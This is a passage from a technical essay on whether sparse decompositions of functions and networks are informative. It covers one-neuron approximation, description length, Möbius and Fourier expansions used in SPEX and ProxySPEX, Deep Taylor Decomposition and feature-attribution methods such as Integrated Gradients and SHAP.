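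1. List all polynomials with rational coefficients as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Such a list exists because one can number the fractions, and therefore also the finite lists of fractions.
2. Copy p₁ onto the interval from 1 to 2, p₂ onto the interval from 3 to 4, and in general p_m onto the interval from 2m−1 to 2m. In symbols, σ(t + 2m − 1) = p_m(t) for t between 0 and 1.
3. Join the pieces across the gaps so that σ has derivatives of every order.
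4. Given a function f and an error ε, find a polynomial on the list that stays within ε of f. One always exists, because polynomials with rational coefficients can approximate any continuous function on an interval.
5. If that polynomial is number m, shift the neuron's input by 2m−1. The neuron now outputs p_m(x).

The shift works as an address in a lookup table stored in σ, and the table is the same for every f. Greater accuracy requires a different address but no more neurons.

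Guliyev and Ismailov (2016), in *A single hidden layer feedforward network with only one neuron*, had already built a version in which σ is a sigmoid. They squeeze each polynomial into a narrow band just below 1, and two extra constants stretch it back to its proper size. They also give an explicit numbering of the polynomials, from which we can calculate some addresses:

| Polynomial | Entry number m |
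|---|---|
| t² | 15 |
| 3t² − t/2 | 524,273 |
| 3.14t | 2^260,110 + 1 |

A neuron that computes t² evaluates σ between 29 and 30. The entry number for 3.14t has more than 78,000 decimal digits, and Guliyev and Ismailov warn that for some functions the entry number is too large for a computer to produce. To approximate a function whose slope never exceeds 1 to within 0.01, their general recipe uses a polynomial of degree about 47,500, and one shift has to encode all its coefficients.

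### Thirty-two neurons for ten inputs

With two or more inputs, one hidden layer of limited size is never enough, whichever continuous σ it uses. Two hidden layers are. Guliyev and Ismailov (2021), in *Approximation capability of two hidden layer feedforward neural networks with fixed weights*, start from the compressed Kolmogorov–Arnold formula, which has a single outer function, and replace each one-variable function with a neuron set to the right address:

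f(x) ≈ Σ_p e_p σ( Σ_q c_pq σ(x_q − θ_pq) − ζ_p ), for p = 1, …, 2d+2 and q = 1, …, d.

They count d neurons in the first layer and 2d+2 in the second, or 3d+2 in total, which is 32 for ten inputs. This undercounts ordinary neurons, which have only one threshold each. Here the threshold θ_pq changes with p, so each first-layer neuron has a different threshold for each second-layer neuron it feeds. Counting ordinary neurons gives d(2d+1) + 2d + 2, or 232 for ten inputs. Either way, the number is the same for every continuous function and every accuracy.

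A variant by Ismailov uses one fewer second-layer neuron and gives all the second-layer neurons the same threshold ζ, which is the address of the outer function. The first-layer thresholds are addresses of the inner functions, which are the same for every f, although a harder f may require more precise copies of them. Almost everything specific to f is therefore in the single number ζ. Two such networks could differ only in ζ, even if one computes a product of ten numbers and the other a weather forecast.

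Ordinary activation functions don't allow this. *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks* (2018) proves, for several specific choices of σ, that networks with a fixed number of layers and units cannot approximate every continuous function. With one input, n ReLU neurons in one layer produce a graph with at most n+1 straight pieces, so closely fitting a zigzag with more turns takes more neurons. The number of ReLU neurons is a useful measure of complexity because the ReLU itself contains almost no information. For larger parts, such as components of a network's weights, a measure of complexity also has to include how much information each part contains.

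### One number for any dataset

The same can be done without a network. In 2018 Steven Piantadosi published an equation with one adjustable number that can fit any scatter plot, and demonstrated it on a drawing of an elephant (Mother Jones, 2018). *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) explains how such a formula can work.

In binary, to four places, the data values 0.75, 0.3125 and 0.5 are 0.1100, 0.0101 and 0.1000. Joining the digits after the point gives 0.110001011000, which is about 0.7715 in decimal and within 1/16 of the first value. Multiplying this number by 16 moves the binary point four places to the right. Dropping the whole-number part then leaves 0.34375, which is within 1/16 of the second value. Repeating both steps gives exactly 0.5, the third value.

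Boué turns this into a smooth formula, f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α), where x is the position in the dataset, τ is the number of binary digits per value, and α is the only parameter fitted to the data. Different values of α give outlines of animals, small colour pictures and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". For 1,000 values at 8 bits each, α must be specified to 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits.

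Boué demonstrates on time series that the formula cannot predict. In the three-value example, a fourth step returns 0 regardless of where the data came from, because no digits are left.

Machine learning theorists measure how flexible a class of yes-or-no rules is by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side have VC dimension 3. They can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but for any four points there is at least one labelling they cannot produce. The VC dimension is infinite if, for every size, the rules can label some set of that size in every possible way.

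The rule "yes if sin(αx) is positive" has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. Take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and suppose we want the labels yes, no and no. Setting α = 1101π produces these labels, since sin(110.1π) is positive while sin(11.01π) and sin(1.101π) are negative. The first three digits of 1101 are the labels in reverse order, with 1 for no and 0 for yes, so labelling more points this way requires more digits.

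### Counting bits instead of parts

A decomposition's simplicity is better measured by its description length in bits than by its number of parts. Picking one of M functions takes log₂ M bits, because k binary digits can distinguish only 2^k cases. Picking one of 1,024 functions takes 10 bits, whether those bits are stored in ten on-off switches, in one neuron's threshold or in the digits of α. There are 2^8000 possible lists of 1,000 8-bit values, so any formula that can reproduce all of them needs 8,000 bits of settings, however few parameters it has.

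A code can give only a few functions shorter descriptions. If no description is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where one ends, then at most one function in 1,024 can have a description at least 10 bits shorter than log₂ M. The central argument requires an informative property to be one that most functions lack, and having a short description meets that requirement.

Grünwald illustrates this in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from fair coin tosses, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third is random but has four times as many 0s as 1s, and it compresses to about 7,200 bits.

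The minimum description length principle, which Grünwald describes, is to choose the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data D when encoded using H. For a table of heights and falling times, H can be the quadratic formula from Newtonian physics, and L(D|H) then covers only the small deviations from it. Boué's formula makes L(D|H) almost zero, but L(H) is as large as the length of the original data, so the formula doesn't shorten the description.

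### Short in which language?

A description can be short in one language and long in another, and Grünwald acknowledges that this could make the choice of hypothesis arbitrary. In the table of polynomials, the entry number for 3.14t takes 260,111 bits, while typing the polynomial as five 8-bit characters takes only 40. For t², the entry number is the shorter description because it is 15, which takes only 4 bits.

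The usual reply is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that the shortest programs for any data D satisfy

|L_A(D) − L_B(D)| ≤ c.

This is because one can write a translator for B in language A and put it in front of any B program, and the translator's length doesn't depend on D. The theorem doesn't cover the numbered list of polynomials, because the list isn't a general-purpose language.

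For small datasets, the constant can outweigh everything else. Someone could add a one-character command to an ordinary language that prints one particular dataset of 8,000 bits. The language would still be general-purpose, and the theorem would still hold, with a constant of around 8,000 bits. This is the same cheat as building a basis around the digits of π, and choosing the language before looking at the data helps prevent it.

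The constant matters less for large objects. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to write down, while a one-megabyte translator takes 8 million. If a decomposition halves the length of the description in one language, it will come close to halving it in any other language with a translator of that size.

No program can find the shortest description of every dataset, so Grünwald recommends more restricted codes whose lengths people can calculate, even though they miss some regularities. A Fourier code, for example, misses the regularity in the digits of π, although a short program can print any number of them.

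### Does a short description predict anything?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, question the inference from simplicity to good prediction. They begin with a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on random labels. The networks fitted the labels almost perfectly, yet networks of the same design predicted well when trained on the true labels. Classical theory guarantees good prediction only for classes of functions too inflexible to fit random labels, so its guarantees don't cover these networks. A popular explanation for their good predictions is that training selects the simplest of the many functions that fit the data, in keeping with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler hypotheses.

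Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems are about the flexibility of a whole class of functions, whereas the new explanation is about the simplicity of a single function. A class can have little flexibility without its functions being simple, as with a class of 1,000 functions that each take millions of bits to describe. They know of no comparable theorem for single functions, whose simplicity also depends on the language used to describe them. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the task look like a general principle of method.

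A calculation shows where that assumption enters. If we fix a language before seeing any data, at most 2^100 functions have a 100-bit description in it. A function that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs will match 1,000 independently drawn examples with a probability below 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10^(−46). The chance that any of the 2^100 candidates is this inaccurate and still matches every example is less than 10^(−15). So a 100-bit function that fits all the examples is almost certainly right on at least 90% of new inputs from the same source.

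This guarantee holds in any language, as long as the language was chosen before seeing the data. It comes from the small number of candidates, which is a property of the class, as Sterkenburg and colleagues would expect. The language determines which functions are candidates, but whether one of them fits depends on the task. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about recent guarantees for compressed networks, which are useful only if the networks that fit the data also compress well.

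They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias of standard ReLU networks toward simple functions suits image classification but works poorly for some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data.

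## When is a sparse Fourier expansion informative?

A function of ten yes/no inputs is a good test of sparsity because it has only 1,024 values, so one can write out any expansion in full and count the terms. Such functions also come up in practice, for example when researchers hide some of the words in a text, record a language model's output, and treat each word as an input that is either present or absent.

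### Two expansions that always work

Let S be the set of inputs that are present, |S| the number of inputs in it, and f(S) the output. The Möbius expansion writes f as a sum of AND terms:

f(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} I(T), where I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) f(T).

The term I(T) contributes only when every input in T is present. Game theorists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi, who used them in his work on bargaining. Each one measures what a group achieves beyond what its smaller subgroups account for.

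The Boolean Fourier expansion uses parities instead:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), where F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S).

Here every term always counts. Its sign depends on whether the number of inputs from T that are present is even or odd. (This and the earlier transform of eight numbers are both cases of Fourier analysis on groups.)

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Suppose a sentiment score is 0 with both "never" and "fails" hidden, −1 with only one of them present, and 2 with both present. The AND coefficients are −1 for each word and 4 for the pair. The Fourier coefficients are 0 for the empty set, −0.5 for each word and 1 for the pair. With both words present, the AND expansion gives −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, and the Fourier expansion gives 0 − (−0.5) − (−0.5) + 1 = 2.

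Both expansions reproduce every function f of n yes/no inputs, even a table of random numbers, using up to 2ⁿ terms. We can build the Möbius expansion by starting from the empty set and working up, setting each set's coefficient to f's value on that set minus the sum of the coefficients of its proper subsets. The Fourier expansion works because the parities cancel in the same way as the waves did in the eight-number example.

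### Parity and AND

Three functions of ten inputs show how much the number of terms depends on the basis.

| Function | AND terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| Parity (1 if an even number of inputs is present, −1 if odd) | 1,024 | 1 |
| AND (1 if all ten are present, otherwise 0) | 1 | 1,024 |
| OR (1 if at least one is present, otherwise 0) | 1,023 | 1,024 |

For parity, the formula for I(S) adds up 2^|S| outputs of size 1, and its alternating signs match the alternating outputs, so the sum is (−2)^|S|. The coefficients therefore range in size from 1 to 1,024, and they nearly cancel to leave an output of 1 or −1. For AND, only one of the 1,024 outputs is non-zero, so every Fourier coefficient is 1/1,024 or −1/1,024.

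Sparsity thus depends on both the function and the basis. Both bases here are standard, and neither was contrived to make a particular function look simple, as a basis built around the digits of π could be. Even so, switching from one to the other completely reverses which function is simple.

The two bases differ much less when each term involves few inputs. An AND of three words expands into at most eight parities of those words, and a parity of three words expands into at most eight ANDs of them. The order of a function, meaning the largest number of inputs in any of its terms, is therefore the same in both bases. Having no term with more than three inputs is a property of the function and doesn't depend on which of the two bases is used. A function of ten inputs with this property has at most 176 of the 1,024 possible terms in either basis.

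### What noise does to the coefficients

Suppose that each of the 1,024 outputs contains independent noise with standard deviation s. To compute the AND coefficient for all ten inputs, we add some of the 1,024 outputs and subtract the rest. Variances add, so the coefficient's noise has standard deviation √1,024 · s, or 32s. For a Fourier coefficient, we also add and subtract outputs this way but then divide by 1,024, so the noise has standard deviation s/32.

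For the ten-input term, this gap is only a matter of scale, because the AND coefficient's signal and noise are both exactly 1,024 times the Fourier coefficient's. The choice of expansion matters in practice when we compare coefficients within each list, because every Fourier coefficient has noise s/32, whereas the noise in an AND coefficient grows with the number of inputs k, as 2^(k/2) · s.

A function that is 1 when the first word is present and 0 otherwise has true Fourier coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5. If s is 0.1, the noise in each is about 0.003, so both are easy to detect. The function's only true AND coefficient is 1, but the noise is 0.57 in each of the 252 five-word AND coefficients, 1.6 in each of the 45 eight-word ones, and 3.2 in the ten-word one. If we sort the AND terms by magnitude, the top of the list will be noise. Both expansions reproduce the noisy outputs exactly, but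 if we measured the outputs again, the two leading Fourier terms would stay the same and most of the leading AND terms would change.

Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on AND terms failed in practice for this reason. They recommend finding the large Fourier coefficients first and then converting them with

I(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ_{T⊇S} F(T).

In the example, this gives −2 × (−0.5) = 1 for the first word and zero for everything else.

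### Do trained networks encode symbolic concepts?

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that trained networks encode a small number of symbolic concepts, each an AND term with a large coefficient. The group typically picks about ten words or image patches and runs the network on every combination of them, replacing the hidden ones with a baseline such as an average value. In "he is a green hand", a network might have a large coefficient for "green" and "hand" together, because the pair means a beginner.

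The group's "universal matching" theorem states that the AND terms reproduce the network's output on every masked version of an input. This is the Möbius expansion again, so it holds for every function and is no evidence that the network encodes concepts. Li and Zhang (2023) themselves raise the worry, in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, that the coefficients might be "just a mathematical transformation". Evidence has to come from sparsity and from the same terms recurring elsewhere, and the theorem guarantees neither.

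Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that the terms are sparse under three conditions:

1. No term involves more than M inputs.
2. On average, the network's confidence rises as more inputs become visible.
3. Hiding inputs does not reduce confidence too sharply. With m′ of the inputs visible instead of m, the average confidence is at least (m′/m)^p times as high, for some constant p.

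Confidence here means the output minus its value with every input hidden. Together, the conditions limit the sum of all the k-input coefficients to roughly a low power of n. This limits how many of those coefficients can exceed a given threshold, though the limit is much looser if positive and negative coefficients largely cancel.

Ren and colleagues tested three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each. The second condition held for 85–90% of the sentences, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. They counted a term as salient if its coefficient was more than 5% of the largest one. The models averaged between 29 and 51 salient terms out of 1,024, while the theoretical limits averaged between 184 and 293. They set M to 9 for this comparison, so the first condition excluded only the ten-word term.

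These counts are informative, because a table of 1,024 independent random numbers would usually have well over half of its AND terms above the same threshold. But dropping the terms below the threshold could still cause a large error, since nine hundred coefficients at 1% of the largest could add up to nine times the largest. The group's plots do show most of the coefficients close to zero.

Ren and colleagues also list functions that are not sparse in the AND basis, including random noise, parity, an OR of many inputs, and the sine of a sum. They exclude parity as atypical of classification because it contains "no inference patterns", but parity is a single pattern in the Fourier basis. Their result is better read as showing that a few AND terms can describe how these networks respond to masked words.

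### Do the same terms recur?

Li and Zhang tested whether terms transfer between inputs. For each category of input, they listed the terms that were most often salient. Lists of 30 to 100 terms usually covered more than 60–80% of the salient terms on individual inputs. They also compared pairs of networks trained separately for the same task. Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient terms were also salient in the other, with the strongest terms overlapping most. For random sets of terms of the same size, the overlap was usually below 5%.

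That baseline may be too easy to beat, because it draws from terms of every order. With ten inputs, only 55 terms involve one or two inputs. If two networks each had 50 salient terms among those 55, they would share at least 45, even if all they had in common was that their salient terms involved few inputs. A stricter baseline would use random sets with the same mix of orders.

Corrupting the training data provided a more convincing control. When Li and Zhang added wrong labels or noise to a dataset of wireless signal strengths, the common lists covered fewer of the network's terms. The AND expansion remained exact throughout, so the theorem does not guarantee transfer.

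*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a null comparison on random networks. In its experiments, training changed the expansion a great deal. Before training, the networks had mostly medium-order terms. Training first removed the medium- and high-order terms, leaving mainly low-order ones, and then gradually added higher-order terms. These added terms appeared at about the time the networks began to overfit.

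However, the starting pattern is easy to explain. Ten inputs give far more medium-order terms than low- or high-order ones, and independent noise in the outputs would produce a similar hump, with the greatest total strength at order six. The comparison also covers only how strength is divided among orders, so it doesn't show how many terms an untrained network needs.

Adding OR terms to the basis means the outputs no longer determine the coefficients. An OR of two inputs can be written as one OR term or as three AND terms, since x OR y = x + y − (x AND y), and with ten inputs there are about 2,000 coefficients to fit 1,024 outputs. The usual remedy is to choose the sparsest combination, but Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, found that the result can depend on where the search starts. When they ran the search twice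 on the same sentence and the same BERT language model and kept the 100 strongest terms of each kind, only 21% of the terms overlapped.

Chen and colleagues then changed the search to favour terms that several networks share. This increased the overlap between two sizes of BERT, between two larger language models, and between two image classifiers of different design. Because the new search was designed to favour overlap, this is weaker evidence than overlap between separate analyses would be.

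### From ten words to a thousand

A text of 1,000 words has 2^1,000 masked versions, so nobody can compute its coefficients by running them all. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, instead assumes that few Fourier coefficients are large and chooses the masks so as to find them:

1. Connect each word to a random selection of eight switches, and show the word when an odd number of its switches are on. The switches have only 256 settings, so this leaves 256 masks.
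2. Run the model on these masks and compute the Fourier transform over the switches. Each of the 256 results is a sum of many of the original coefficients. If only about 100 of those are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient.
3. Repeat the runs with a chosen group of words flipped between visible and hidden. The coefficient F(T) changes sign exactly when the group contains an odd number of words from T. Over many such groups, the pattern of sign changes identifies T. The groups come from an error-correcting code, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
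4. Subtract each coefficient found from the sums that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so the search can continue.

SPEX uses three separate sets of switch connections. For a text of 1,000 words, the total comes to about 43,000 runs of the model.

To measure faithfulness, Kang and colleagues used the expansion to predict the model's output on 10,000 random masks of each text and computed the R² of those predictions. The table compares SPEX with the best method that gives each word or sentence a single weight. They tested DistilBERT on the sentiment of film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA.

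| Task | Inputs per text | Average number of terms | R², SPEX | R², single weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Sentiment | 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

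We learn little from the perfect score in the first row, because for texts of up to 14 words SPEX is allowed more runs than there are possible masks, so it can come close to computing the whole transform. The long reviews are a real test, because 82 of the 2^1,000 terms would account for practically none of the variation in an irregular function of 1,000 inputs. Here they account for 71%. But single-word weights alone account for 59%, so most of the success comes from the score being roughly a sum over words. On long texts in DROP, interactions add only 7 percentage points, and 45% of the variation remains unexplained.

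Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model runs needed by using a further regularity. In the models they studied, a large coefficient for a group of words usually came with large coefficients for its subgroups. When they listed a given number of the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the subgroups one word smaller than a listed group were also on the list. ProxySPEX therefore fits an ensemble of small decision trees, which learn nested patterns well, to the model's outputs on masked inputs, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. It matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs, and about 200 coefficients were enough.

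AND terms would produce this nesting. An AND of three words has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the words, while a parity of three words has only one, for all three words together. So the nesting suggests that the models' interactions look more like ANDs than parities, even though the method works in the parity basis. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that ProxySPEX does worse on sparse functions without nesting.

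*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) extends this approach with ProxySHAP. ProxySHAP also fits trees but extracts interaction scores from them without computing Fourier coefficients, which is much faster for deep trees. These scores extend Shapley values, which divide credit among single inputs. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and it still worked with more than 1,000 inputs.

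ProxySHAP can also estimate and correct for the trees' errors, but noise limits the correction. For Shapley interactions among k of n inputs, the bound on the correction's variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. With 100 inputs and groups of three, keeping this bound small takes far more than 10,000 runs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. Without the correction, the scores describe the trees, so they describe the model only as well as the trees fit it.

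### Behaviour and mechanism

A sparse expansion that accurately predicts a model's output on masks it was not fitted to gives us knowledge of the model's behaviour and can suggest experiments. Kang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The text ends by saying that pulling it may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave many words in that last sentence negative coefficients, although the sentence should have made the right answer easier. When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

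This knowledge is local, however. SPEX fits a new expansion for each text, and random masks hide about half of the words, so a good R² means that the expansion fits masked versions of that one text. The expansion for one film review doesn't predict the score of another. Li and Zhang's lists of recurring terms generalize further across inputs, but only for inputs with about ten parts.

The expansion also doesn't identify the mechanism, because every coefficient is calculated from outputs alone. One program can find the parity of ten inputs by flipping a bit for each input that is present. Another can count the inputs that are present and check whether the total is even, and a third can look up the answer in a table of 1,024 entries. All three have the same single Fourier term and the same 1,024 AND terms. Ren and colleagues (2024) accept that a network can have a large AND term without having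 any neuron that computes it. Butler and colleagues likewise distinguish which combinations of inputs matter from how the model computes with them.

One can also apply the method to a network's components by treating them as the yes/no inputs. Butler and colleagues did this with attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between pieces of text. They switched off different sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on history questions. They then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep. The resulting models scored higher on new questions than models whose heads were chosen by single-head weights or by taking the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions between heads in the same layer were more important in later layers.

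Switching heads off intervenes on real parts of the network, so it reveals more about the network's organization than hiding words does. But the expansion still describes only how accuracy depends on which heads are on. A large positive AND term for two heads in different layers means that they contribute more together than separately. The later head may use the earlier head's output, or both may supply information to a third component, and the coefficient would be the same in either case.

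## Do Taylor expansions and exact sums show what each input does?

The expansions in the previous section treat each input as present or absent, but inputs such as pixels, incomes and doses vary by degree. The classic expansion for functions of such inputs is the Taylor series, which builds a function out of powers. Its coefficients come from the function's derivatives at a single point, which someone has to choose. Many methods that score each input's contribution to a network's output depend on a similar choice.

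### Taylor's formula and its limits

If f has k+1 continuous derivatives, then for any starting point a,

f(x) = f(a) + f′(a)(x − a) + … + f⁽ᵏ⁾(a)(x − a)ᵏ/k! + R(x),

where R(x) = (1/k!) ∫ₐˣ (x − t)ᵏ f⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(t) dt.

The formula is exact for every such function because the remainder R is the difference between the function and the sum of the power terms. The power terms describe the function well only where R is small, and adding more terms doesn't always make R smaller.

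- The function 1/(1+x²) is smooth everywhere. Around zero its series is 1 − x² + x⁴ − …, which converges only for |x| below 1. At x = 2 the function equals 0.2, but the partial sums run 1, −3, 13, −51. The cause is a point off the real line, since 1 + x² is zero at the imaginary number i, at distance 1 from the starting point.
- The function exp(−1/x²), with the value 0 at zero, has derivatives of every order, and at zero they all vanish. Its series is therefore 0 everywhere, while the function is 0.37 at x = 1. Adding this function to any other leaves all the coefficients at zero unchanged, so they don't identify the function.
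- The ReLU has no derivative at its kink. Expanding it from 1 gives x, which is wrong for negative inputs, and expanding it from −1 gives 0, which is wrong for positive ones.

### One product, several accounts

Take f(x, y) = xy at the point (1, 1), where it equals 1. To first order, the expansion from a starting point (a, b) is

xy ≈ ab + b(x − a) + a(y − b).

We can naturally read the second term as x's contribution and the third as y's. The remainder is (x − a)(y − b).

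| Starting point | Value there | Credit to x | Credit to y | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The function, the input and the theorem are the same in every row, and every row adds up to 1. Each row is correct for its own starting point. For example, only y changes between (1, 0) and (1, 1), so y accounts for the whole difference. Reporting "the contribution of x" without a starting point is a mistake, because for this function that contribution depends on the starting point.

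### Deep Taylor Decomposition

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) use this kind of expansion to explain image classifiers. Their heatmap gives every pixel a relevance score. They want the scores to be non-negative and to add up to the network's output, but point out that this isn't enough. Splitting the output equally among all pixels meets both conditions for every image, and so does giving all of it to the first pixel.

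They therefore take the scores from a Taylor expansion. Its starting point, the root point, is an input for which the output is zero, ideally the same image with only the object blurred out. They keep just the first-order terms, because most higher-order terms involve several pixels and are harder to divide among them. (In the first row of the table, that would discard everything.)

A good root point for a whole network is hard to find, so the method works neuron by neuron:

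1. Start with the network's output as the relevance to divide.
2. For each neuron in the layer below the output, treat its relevance as a function of its own inputs. Choose a root point where this function is zero, and expand to first order. Each term is one input's share.
3. Add up the shares that each lower neuron receives, and repeat until the relevance reaches the pixels.

A neuron that computes ReLU(2u − v) has an activation of 3 when u = 2 and v = 1. Any point on the line 2u = v can serve as the root. Three common rules choose the root as follows.

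| Rule for choosing the root | Root point | Score of u | Score of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point on the line | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Change only inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| The origin | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 |

The scores add up to 3 with no remainder because the neuron is linear on this side of its kink. Raising v always lowers the activation here, yet v's score is positive, zero or negative depending on the rule.

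### What the root points allow

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examines how much freedom this leaves in a whole network. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and a first-order expansion is reliable only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge these regions.

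If the root points stay fixed when the input moves slightly, the scores reduce to the network's gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root. When the root is zero, this is gradient times input, a simpler method that researchers had argued for replacing, partly because gradients are noisy.

The root points can also move with the input. In the simplest case, a neuron with activation a has relevance c(a − r), where r is its root value. The next step down differentiates this expression, which gives c(1 − r′), where r′ is the rate at which the root moves as a changes. The theory puts no limit on r′, so this factor can take any value. For example, r′ = −9 makes it 10c. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify virtually any explanation.

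People who use the method apply a few fixed rules and don't tune root points to get the heatmap they want. This only partly answers the charge of arbitrariness, because the theory gives no reason to prefer one rule to another. Sixt and Landgraf quote a later guide by the method's developers that recommends asking users which kind of explanation they find most understandable.

They also checked whether the usual rules keep root points in the right region. They ran 1,000 random inputs through an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons and compared the gradient at each input with the gradient at its root points. Equal gradients are necessary for sharing a region, but not sufficient. For one rule, the gradients agreed in only 38.7% of cases, and none of the four rules reached 100%. For the same rule, 13.85% of the root points gave exactly the same network output as the original input,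 so there was no difference to explain. This test on one small random network shows that the rules don't guarantee root points in the right region, but it doesn't measure how often they fail in trained networks.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found evidence of a practical failure in trained networks too. Heatmaps from Deep Taylor and several related methods did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. One popular rule passes down only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries. As more of these matrices are multiplied together, the columns of the product quickly become nearly proportional, so the heatmap has almost the same pattern whatever the later layers compute.

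Leila Arras and colleagues defended this rule in 2022. They asked a network questions about pictures of simple objects and found that the heatmaps highlighted the right objects. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the test on 1,000 heatmaps. The maps changed with the question, which enters the network before its final layers. But explaining a wrong answer gave practically the same map as explaining the right one, so a heatmap can highlight the relevant object while barely depending on the answer. Using different rules for different layers makes the maps respond to the answer, although Sixt and Landgraf find that the maps' finer detail still doesn't depend on the later convolutional layers.

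Even the order of multiplication can change the scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines a rule for transformers that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. Suppose the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 3 and 4, so their product is 24. The rule gives x₃ a score of 12 and the others 6 each if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but it gives the 12 to x₁ if the network computes x₁(x₂x₃).

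### Scores that must add up

Other methods accept any baseline input x′, such as a black image, and require the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), a requirement called completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that the baseline is unavoidable. If f is a nonzero constant, no input affects it, so every score should be zero, but then the scores can't add up to f(x).

Integrated Gradients, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as the most widely used method of its family, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each input's effect along the way:

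IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. SHAP, which uses Shapley values, instead switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones. It averages each input's effect over all possible orders, and usually over many baselines drawn from the training data.

For xy at (1, 1), both methods split the credit equally if the baseline is (0, 0), which looks more sensible than the first-order Taylor terms. With baseline (1, 0), y still gets all the credit, and with baseline (2, 0), x gets −0.5 and y gets 1.5. The methods can also disagree. For x²y at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x two thirds of the credit, and SHAP gives it half. All of these sums are exact, but completeness is a single equation, so it can't determine the 1,000 scores of a function with 1,000 inputs.

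Shapley values also discard information in the AND terms, because they divide each term equally among its inputs. In the "never fails" example, the terms were −1 for each word and 4 for the pair, so each word scores −1 + 2 = 1. A model that simply adds 1 for each visible word has the same scores. But hiding "never" lowers that model's output from 2 to 1, while it lowers the original model's output from 2 to −1.

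### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. A user wants to know how a model's output responds when one input moves within a distance δ of its current value, for example whether it rises or falls, and sees only the attribution scores. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if f is a sum of one-variable functions, each input's score is the one its own function would get alone.
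- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline has some probability of lying nearby but outside the range of δ. A baseline at one fixed point outside that range also qualifies.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine the local behaviours in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size usually are.

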